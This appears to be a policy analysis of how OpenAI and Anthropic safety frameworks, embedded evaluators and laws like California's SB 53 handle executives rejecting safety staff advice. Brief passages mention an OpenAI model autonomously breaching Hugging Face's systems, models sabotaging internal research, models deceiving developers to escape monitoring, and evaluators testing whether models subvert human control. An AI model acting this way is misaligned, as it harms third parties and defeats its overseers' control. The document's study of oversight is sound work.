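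The framework's text partly supports both readings. One column of its main table lists the safeguards required at each threshold. For High cyber capability, these include protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that the safeguards address. The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the requirement as written, at least for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's reading fits the requirement's purpose, since a model that can't act for long without direction is less likely to carry out sabotage.

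OpenAI's defence also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The framework lists that ability under "Research Categories", which include abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. So OpenAI might not yet have been able to test the model properly for long-range autonomy.

OpenAI explained its interpretation in the system card it published with the model. When a company clarifies an ambiguous rule while releasing a product the rule covers, it is bound to look as if it chose the convenient meaning, even if it always understood the rule that way. OpenAI could have avoided this by amending the table months earlier. A California law now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the disagreement is also about whether OpenAI broke the law. No regulator or court appears to have settled it.

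A similar argument followed in July, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model, which OpenAI was using internally, seemed to have met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The founder of the Midas Project agreed.

If they were right, the framework's rule on halting development applied. But one route to the Critical threshold requires "novel strategies" for attacking "hardened targets", and people could argue at length about whether this attack qualified. Since the SAG can rely on its overall judgment as well as test scores, an outsider who reads the criteria differently can accuse the company of misjudging a model but will struggle to prove that it broke a rule.

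### Why an authorised override gives staff nothing to report

Suppose the safety lead in the six-week example works at Anthropic and files a noncompliance report after the chief executive releases the model on schedule. The investigator will check whether the release broke a rule. The chief executive and the RSO have the final say, so if they both approved the release and followed the required steps, they broke no rule. The investigator should then find the report unsubstantiated, even if the safety lead was right about the filters.

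The directors might still hear about the disagreement, since the quarterly updates cover unsubstantiated reports. A safety lead could file a report that was bound to fail just to bring the disagreement to the board. This would be a poor way to do it, because the safety lead would have to accuse colleagues of a breach they hadn't committed, and the board might not hear about it until as much as three months after the release.

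At OpenAI, the safety lead could raise the matter honestly, because an AI safety concern doesn't have to allege a breach. The company's examples include "insufficient mitigations for known misuse or safety risks." But Compliance would then ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. In the six-week example they had, because the chief executive read the advice, understood it and disagreed. Compliance could therefore close the case without telling the SSC.

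OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether leaders made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, disagreement alone "does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair, since a company couldn't function if employees complained every time they lost an argument. But employees can apply the test only if they know the reasoning, and the framework doesn't require the chief executive to write it down.

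Version 3 of Anthropic's RSP also narrowed what can count as a breach. The company describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public plan for improving its protections, as "not hard commitments", so missing one isn't noncompliance. It can also abandon a protection described in a Risk Report and still comply, as long as it later reports noteworthy changes. The remaining requirements are mostly procedural. For example, Anthropic would break the policy if it went ahead mainly because of marginal risk without the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), or if it retaliated against someone who filed a report.

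Both companies could close most of this gap by letting staff use the same channel to notify directors of a rejected safety recommendation without alleging wrongdoing. There would be nothing to investigate, which addresses the reasonable objection that executives shouldn't face an investigation for using their legitimate authority. The directors would get the advice and the decision, and could ask for the reasons if the record didn't contain them.

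### Changing the rule before anyone breaks it

A company that expects to breach its safety policy can amend the policy first. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated its ASL-3 protections, including that standard.

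The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It defined sophisticated insiders by their access, so they included the employees best placed to steal the weights, those who had or could request access to the systems that process them.

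Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the policy's changelog. It argued that the danger from weapons advice comes from many people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft of the model's weights. It said employees add little to this risk because few of them could steal the weights. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic mainly worried that the model would sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without any theft.

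The argument about research models is persuasive, but the argument about weapons is less so. An employee who leaked the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't recall the weights the way it could fix a jailbreak. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained at the time that Anthropic had lowered the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it.

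It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic could have met the old standard. If it couldn't, releasing Claude Opus 4 under the old wording would have violated the policy, and an employee could have reported the violation, which the company would have had to investigate. The same release complied with the new wording. It also isn't known whether anyone on the security staff advised against the amendment. If someone did, the company overrode that advice when it changed the footnote, before it decided to release the model.

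Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause, but it handled this one better. It wanted to prepare for a situation in which it would pause while less careful rivals continued, and it acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen." Changing a rule at that stage is better than changing it the week before a launch, because people can debate the principle without a particular product at stake.

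The company kept narrower commitments to delay. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It says it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. An employee could report a breach of the commitments to delay, but would have to show that the company had the evidence and ignored it. The company decides what counts as clear or strong evidence.

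A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which the company also revised in July 2026. Under the revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly accelerate research but other factors slow it, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady overall progress would not be evidence of that. This is defensible, but a model could then speed up research a great deal without triggering the commitments to delay.

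At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It logs the changes and has usually explained them, whereas the public learns less when an executive rejects advice about a particular model. But the procedure doesn't require the log to mention that safety staff opposed a change. Anthropic could record such opposition in the log and publish amendments a few weeks before they take effect, so that critics could object while the old rule still applied.

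## What the public and regulators are told

The chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic can reject safety advice and release a model without breaking any internal rule or disclosing the disagreement outside the company. Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish and what the law requires it to file. Companies have published and filed more since 2025, but nearly all the new material describes the models and their safeguards rather than how companies decided to release them.

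### OpenAI's published reasoning

OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, along with its test results and, for models above the High threshold, its safeguards. The Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for this, but when OpenAI announced the framework in April 2025, it said it would keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models. That same month it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

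Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI published its reasoning. It explained that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also described the safeguards this required and what users would notice. The document is detailed enough for a security specialist to dispute, but its headings cover capabilities, abuse and monitoring, not what the advisers recommended or who made the decision.

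If OpenAI lowers its safeguards under the marginal-risk clause, it must acknowledge this publicly and share information showing that the remaining safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have used the clause. An acknowledgement would show that a requirement had dropped, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group had opposed the change. It is also required only for formal reductions. In the six-week example, a chief executive who hurried because a rival was about to launch, but judged the filters good enough under the existing rule, would have nothing to acknowledge.

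### Anthropic's Risk Reports and their reviewers

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic argues separately for each threat that the danger from its models is acceptable. One chapter covers chemical and biological weapons, and another covers automated AI research. The company removes some passages before publication. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

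Because readers can't see redacted text, it helps to have an outsider assess the redactions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the complete version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions on four criteria. For the automated-research section of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR read a version with five passages that the public couldn't read, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

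METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one, which it wrote expecting changes to Anthropic's report, and an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore follow part of an argument between the company and an outside critic, but they have no similar record of arguments inside the company.

No system card or Risk Report from 2026 is publicly known to state that safety staff advised against going ahead. The staff may have agreed every time, the companies may have changed their plans until the staff agreed, or somebody may have objected and the document left out the objection. Readers can't tell which from the finished document.

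The closest precedent is from 2025. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to find flaws in the company's safety arguments, reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk, and Anthropic published the review next to the report. METR (2025) had seen an unredacted draft of the review, so it could have noticed if Anthropic had softened the published version. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its own assessment most depended on, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

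If Anthropic always published the internal review in full, outsiders would see a good deal of staff disagreement, but they might still miss the six-week case. A reviewer of a Risk Report judges whether its argument holds up, and a safety lead could accept the argument about overall risk while thinking that a particular release should wait for a particular test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

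In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and reporting incidents (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

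In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

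If the six-week release happened at Anthropic, METR could probably find out that the safety lead's advice had been rejected. The advice would normally be among the risk team's documents, and a colleague might mention the decision. METR could probably publish it too, since a decision to reject safety advice is a company practice.

The weakness is that METR still can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged material. The disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo depended on whether OpenAI's lawyers had given an opinion, and privilege protects lawyers' opinions. Copying a lawyer into a conversation doesn't make it privileged, but METR would have trouble checking a claim that it was.

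METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic, which is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, is in this tier. In the six-week example, the unfinished tests concern weapons filters, so the biosecurity specialists would be best able to judge the safety lead's worry. They would need Anthropic's permission to write about it.

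OpenAI's arrangements, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR had proposed.
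- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these projects is about executives' decisions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argued that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main point of embedding evaluators. The closest is a follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

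An assessor could still hear about an override by accident, but none has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

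Publishing this information is harder still. Apollo can't publish anything based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose the safety lead tells Apollo, in an approved conversation, that she asked for six weeks and the chief executive refused. If OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but the public might not learn what she said. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

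The attestation rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do real damage. It would be much less of an obstacle if executives had to record their overrides in writing, since Apollo could then use the record to confirm that an override had happened, provided it was given access.

Staff may also hesitate to talk. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

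Another concern is whether the evaluators are independent. Before Anthropic announced its terms, SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check because its staff have social ties to AI companies' employees and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The publication terms address some of these concerns, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly for the evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

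### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to resemble it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

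| | Main filings | Recipient and deadline | Maximum penalty | Protection for staff who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Public, by the release date, for the model report; state Office of Emergency Services every three months for internal use and within 15 days for incidents (24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger) | $1 million per violation | Yes, for staff who work on these risks, including when they go to the attorney general |
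| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework and safety incidents, on similar lines | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No special channel; the state's general whistleblower law applies |
| EU, code of practice | Safety framework; Model Report; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, normally by the release date for the Model Report and within 2 to 15 days for incidents, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Yes, under the EU whistleblower directive; the AI Office also runs a reporting tool |

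SB 53 places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before or when they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The statute doesn't require them to disclose what their own safety staff recommended.

Its incident reports cover only things that have gone wrong. A critical safety incident is, roughly, one in which a catastrophic risk has caused harm, someone has died or been injured because a developer lost control of a model or its weights, or a model has deceived its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The chief executive's decision in the six-week example is none of these. Even OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been hurt, would probably count only as the last of these, if at all.

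SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would violate this rule if it announced "our safety team approved this release" after the safety lead had asked for six more weeks. Announcing "we concluded that the risk is acceptable" probably wouldn't violate it, because the company did reach that conclusion.

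California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, as its framework under that law. Most of its rules on advice and decisions are in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as covering situations where its practices go beyond current legal requirements. A breach of the Preparedness Framework is therefore not automatically a breach of SB 53. Under the governance framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and this rule has legal force. A chief executive who agreed with the safety lead that the risk was too high but released the model anyway would break it, while one who released the model because they disagreed with the safety lead would not.

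SB 53 is more useful to the safety lead than to the public. It protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if she doesn't allege a violation. The safety lead could argue to the attorney general that untested filters pose such a danger, though this is debatable.

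Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This partly fills the gap in the companies' own reporting policies, under which staff have no breach to report when an override is authorised. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the relevant risks, so a product engineer who saw the same email might not qualify.

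New York's act adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a dedicated office, but it too covers models' risks and safety practices, not rejected advice. Illinois's frontier AI measure, SB 315, can also be judged by whether it would reveal the six-week override. A duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents would not reveal it, and an audit would do so only if the auditor had to compare advice with decisions.

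The EU code comes closest to requiring disclosure. In its Model Report to the AI Office, a company must justify accepting the risk, give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead. The code mentions the influence of outside evaluators on the decision but not internal dissent. Still, it would be hard to describe honestly how the chief executive reached the six-week decision without saying that the safety lead had advised against it. A company that wanted to leave this out could describe only the procedure, for example by writing that the chief executive decided after reviewing the safety team's assessment.

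In its governance framework, OpenAI promises, in wording close to the code's, to document the justification and the conditions. It doesn't make a similar promise to describe how it reached the decision, though it still has to as a signatory to the code.

The AI Office receives the full Model Report. The public may get only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, so it could ask a company a follow-up question and fine it for a misleading answer.

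### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Press reports of the signing describe commitments on internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. CNBC quotes the auditor commitment as "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord has no known filing deadline, penalty or protected channel for staff.

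The wording is also broad enough that a company could meet the partner requirement by hiring an auditor to check its network security. That auditor would have no reason to ask whether the chief executive took the safety lead's advice. OpenAI presents its four November pilots as fulfilling the accord, which thezvi concedes is plausible, but he adds that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

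### The six-week release under each rule

In the example, the company releases the model on 1 June, the safety lead wanted to wait until 13 July, and nothing goes wrong.

| Rule | What the company files or publishes | Must the rejected advice appear? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | System card with the reasoning for deployment | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Analysis of the new model, then the next Risk Report | No |
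| California, SB 53 | Public report on the model by 1 June | No, though the company can't claim that the safety lead agreed |
| New York, RAISE Act (for a release in June 2027) | Safety framework; no incident to report | No |
| EU code of practice | Model Report to the AI Office, normally by 1 June | Arguably, in the description of how the company decided; the public summary can omit it |
| White House accord | Nothing known | No |

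If the model helped someone make a weapon in July, the company would have to report the harm in California, New York and the EU. Investigators would then have a reason to ask for the file and might learn about the six weeks, but by then it would be too late to use them.

### When a regulator has to ask

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which his office calls one of at least 80 incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Its claims are public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter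 to the case.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). His office served a subpoena in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). The state says it doesn't know the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

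OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published a technical report and an independent one. No court has tested the allegations, but they concern an attack that OpenAI had publicly admitted, so the state had specific events to ask about. When an override is not followed by an incident, investigators have no such event to name in a subpoena.

Bonta blames the attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Records of what safety staff advised and what executives did would be the most direct evidence of whether he is right, and they might help OpenAI as easily as the state. Unless a law requires such records, the state can't be sure they exist.

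### Disclosure in place of fixed commitments

Until recently, the main hope for frontier safety frameworks was that companies would commit in advance to adding certain protections or stopping if a model crossed a threshold. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies much more on disclosure. The company explains the risk and its reasons for proceeding, and readers judge for themselves.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, and the company itself have defended the change. They argue that tests near a threshold rarely give a clear answer, so somebody has to make a judgement, and the consequences of a "yes" tempt that person to say "not yet" or to define the threshold so that no current model reaches it. In their view, that person is freer to be candid if a "yes" only requires the company to write an honest chapter about the risk.

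The record only partly supports this. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity on the same precautionary basis. It later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, even though its framework called for halting development at that level. So companies do sometimes admit to crossing thresholds that trigger burdensome requirements. But in each case the company already had suitable protections or could put them in place within weeks. Neither company had to choose between reporting a finding honestly and avoiding an open-ended pause, the situation that most worries Anthropic.

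Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, accept much of Anthropic's argument, but they expect a candid chapter followed by a release to provoke less reaction than a broken promise to pause. Critics can easily tell whether a company has kept a promise to pause.

If the company in the six-week example had promised never to release a model with unfinished filter tests, a journalist could report on 1 June that it had broken its promise. If it had promised only to explain its decision, the journalist would have a paragraph on why the chief executive thought monitoring was good enough, and would need an expert to say whether that was reasonable.

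The two positions are closer than they look, because both depend on how much an admission hurts the company. If customers left or the attorney general investigated, the report would restrain the company more, but the people writing it would again be tempted to find the risk acceptable. Having an outside group write the finding eases this problem. METR, for example, doesn't lose a launch by concluding that a risk is high, which is a good reason to care about its right to publish.

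SB 53 gives companies an incentive to promise disclosure rather than action, because it holds them to whatever they have published. A developer whose framework promises a pause can break the law by not pausing, but if the framework promises only an explanation, the developer can meet that promise by explaining its decision. The incentive is probably modest, because the maximum fine of $1 million is small next to the revenue from a major model. Lawmakers could remove the incentive by setting a minimum themselves, for example by requiring companies to state in every report on a new model whether their safety staff recommended the release.

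## Whether having to give reasons changes decisions and advice

If a law required every report on a new model to state whether safety staff had recommended the release, readers would learn about some overrides that they can't see now. The requirement might also change what the chief executive decides or what the staff are willing to recommend. Nobody appears to have tested either effect at an AI company. The evidence comes from psychology laboratories, doctors' surgeries, British listed companies, the US central bank and a nuclear regulator, so its usefulness depends on how well it applies to one executive making a rare decision in which a mistake could cause extremely serious harm.

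### What an override costs the chief executive

A simple model with invented numbers shows what a record would have to do to change the decision in the six-week example. Suppose that releasing on schedule is worth G = 10 to the chief executive, counting money, reputation and anything else he or she values, and that waiting is worth 0. The release causes serious harm with probability h = 0.05. If it does, the override becomes known with probability d, in which case the chief executive loses L = 100, perhaps through dismissal or a lawsuit. The expected loss from the override is h × d × L.

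Without a formal record, an investigator might still find the emails or talk to the safety lead, so let d = 0.4. The expected penalty is then 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2. A record that raises d to 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 4.5, which is still below the gain of 10, so the release goes ahead. Even if discovery were certain, the expected penalty would be only 5, because people would look at the record only after a harm, and that harm probably won't happen. With d at 0.9, L would have to be above about 222, or h above about 11%, for the record to deter the chief executive by itself.

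Now suppose the company must also notify a body that can stop the release, and that this body does so with probability r = 0.3. A chief executive who is stopped loses face and some of the directors' confidence, at a cost of C = 20. The expected payoff from overriding the advice is

(1 − r)(G − hdL) − rC = 0.7 × (10 − 4.5) − 0.3 × 20 = −2.15.

The chief executive does better by waiting. Most of the change comes from the notice, since the payoff would still be −0.4 with d back at 0.4. But trying is worthwhile if C is below about 12.8. If the directors are friendly and a refusal would do the chief executive almost no harm, so that C = 2, the payoff is 3.25.

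The relevant h is the chief executive's own estimate of the risk, and chief executives probably override advice mostly when they think the adviser is exaggerating. One who puts the risk at 1% instead of 5% gets a payoff of 0.37 even with notice and C = 20, and so goes ahead. Deterrence is therefore weakest for the executives who are most confident that the risk is low, and who may need it most.

L can also fall, because the chief executive can share the blame if the record shows that the directors heard the objection and let the release proceed. With L at 40, the expected cost is 1.8, compared with 2 when there is no record. Directors also have reason to want their discussion recorded, because the record helps protect them from liability.

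| Situation | Expected payoff from overriding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No record, no notice | 8 | Release |
| Record only | 5.5 | Release |
| Record that spreads blame (L = 40) | 8.2 | Release |
| Record and notice, C = 20 | −2.15 | Wait |
| Record and notice, C = 2 | 3.25 | Release |
| Record and notice, C = 20, chief executive believes h = 0.01 | 0.37 | Release |

The model assumes that the chief executive has already estimated the risk. But writing a page about the safety lead's objection might change that estimate, and psychologists have studied a similar question for decades.

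### Reasons written before the decision and after it

Having to justify a decision sometimes makes people think harder and sometimes makes them defend their position more stubbornly. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when each happens. They concluded that people are most self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how the judgment was reached than about its outcome. People who have already committed to a decision tend to put their effort into defending it.

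In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 participants to write down their thoughts on four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition, with five minutes for each. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation, and some of these knew nothing about that person's views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the other half did so afterwards.

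Trained scorers then rated the complexity of the thinking from 1 to 7. An answer that considered only one side scored 1, one that acknowledged two sides scored 3, and one that explained how to weigh them scored 5. Among participants who wrote first, those who expected to face a stranger averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the anonymous group. Among those who had already marked a position, the anonymous group scored higher, averaging 1.64 compared with 1.39 for those who expected to face a stranger.

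The participants in the second half also knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, but their thinking still became simpler once they had taken a position. So a standing rule that executives must explain overrides may not be enough, even if they all know about it in advance. If the chief executive has announced a 1 June launch to customers before the safety lead's advice arrives, the page written on 29 May will probably defend that date. According to staff, OpenAI also set GPT-4o's launch date before it had the test results. A written reply would do more good if the company required it before setting a date.

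Who reads the reasons also matters. Participants who expected to talk to a liberal or a conservative moved their stated opinions towards that person's, at least if they had time to think first. On a 7-point scale where higher meant more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal 5.48, and those expecting a conservative 4.36. A chief executive knows the company's directors well and can guess which reasons they will like. An outside reader, such as the attorney general's staff or an evaluator, is more like a stranger whose views the executive doesn't know.

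These effects are real but modest. All the averages were near the bottom of the complexity scale, participants risked nothing worse than an awkward conversation, and more complex thinking isn't necessarily better judgment. The research on defensiveness may apply best to company leaders, because executives are more committed to their plans than participants are to an opinion about tuition. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A chief executive who is in trouble with the directors and has a launch to defend is in a similar position.

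In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". A later review by other researchers, *Lessons from five decades*, covers 266 experiments in 211 articles from 1970 to 2016, far more studies than the 1999 review. The most commonly reported effect was that people took longer to decide. Taking longer is a plausible but weak benefit for a release decision made in a hurry.

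Experiments with professionals have had mixed results. A study described by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, gave regulators and students a judgment task with conflicting and incomplete information. Those who expected to account for their judgment could take longer, recall the information more accurately and avoid giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. But *Do the Right Thing*, which used a simulated meeting with advertising agency staff, found that accountability also led participants to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. The chief executive of an AI company may face similar pressure, because they answer to investors as well as directors, and investors mostly want products to launch.

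Requiring reasons only for overrides also penalises just one kind of mistake. A chief executive who rejects the safety lead's advice has to write a page, while one who accepts six weeks of unnecessary delay writes nothing. Tetlock and Mellers explain in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, that accountability can make people better at telling real threats from false alarms, or can just make them readier to accept one type of error to avoid the other. If an override record had only the second effect, the company would delay more releases without getting better at choosing which to delay. Someone who thinks that AI companies now err heavily towards releasing would still welcome that, but someone who thinks that safety staff are too cautious would not, and could reasonably ask the company to write down its reasons for long delays as well.

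Tetlock and Mellers also compare holding people accountable for the process behind a judgment with holding them accountable for its outcome. When a danger is rare, ignoring good advice usually does no harm, so a board that judged executives on outcomes would conclude that ignoring it was fine. The alternative is to judge the process, but Tetlock and Mellers report a worry that people accountable for process will put their effort into looking rigorous, until the procedure becomes a ritual that keeps critics quiet. Two bodies of evidence show what this looks like in practice.

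### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics can't treat. In a US experiment, doctors who ordered one for such an infection saw an alert that summarised the guidelines and asked for a written justification. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* reports that the justification went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the doctor wrote nothing, the record showed "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Doctors who cancelled the order didn't have to give a justification.

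The first trial was inconclusive. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016) compared about 3,300 visits in the year before the trial with about 3,100 during it. Prescribing for infections that didn't warrant antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2%, but the drop was not significantly linked to the justification alert or the other two measures. All the doctors had taken an educational module and agreed to take part, which may have been enough to change their habits.

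A larger trial separated the effects better. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, followed 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. Some practices used a justification alert, which left clinicians free to prescribe but prompted them to write a sentence of explanation that a colleague might read. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% at these practices, and from 24.1% to 13.1% at practices with no special measures. A systematic review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, puts the extra reduction with the alert at 7.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 9.1.

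Linder and colleagues reported in 2017 that in the twelve months after the researchers switched the alerts off, the rate at the justification practices rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the rate at the comparison practices fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. The two groups were no longer clearly different. The earlier improvement had come from doctors being asked for reasons, more than from any lasting change in how they prescribed.

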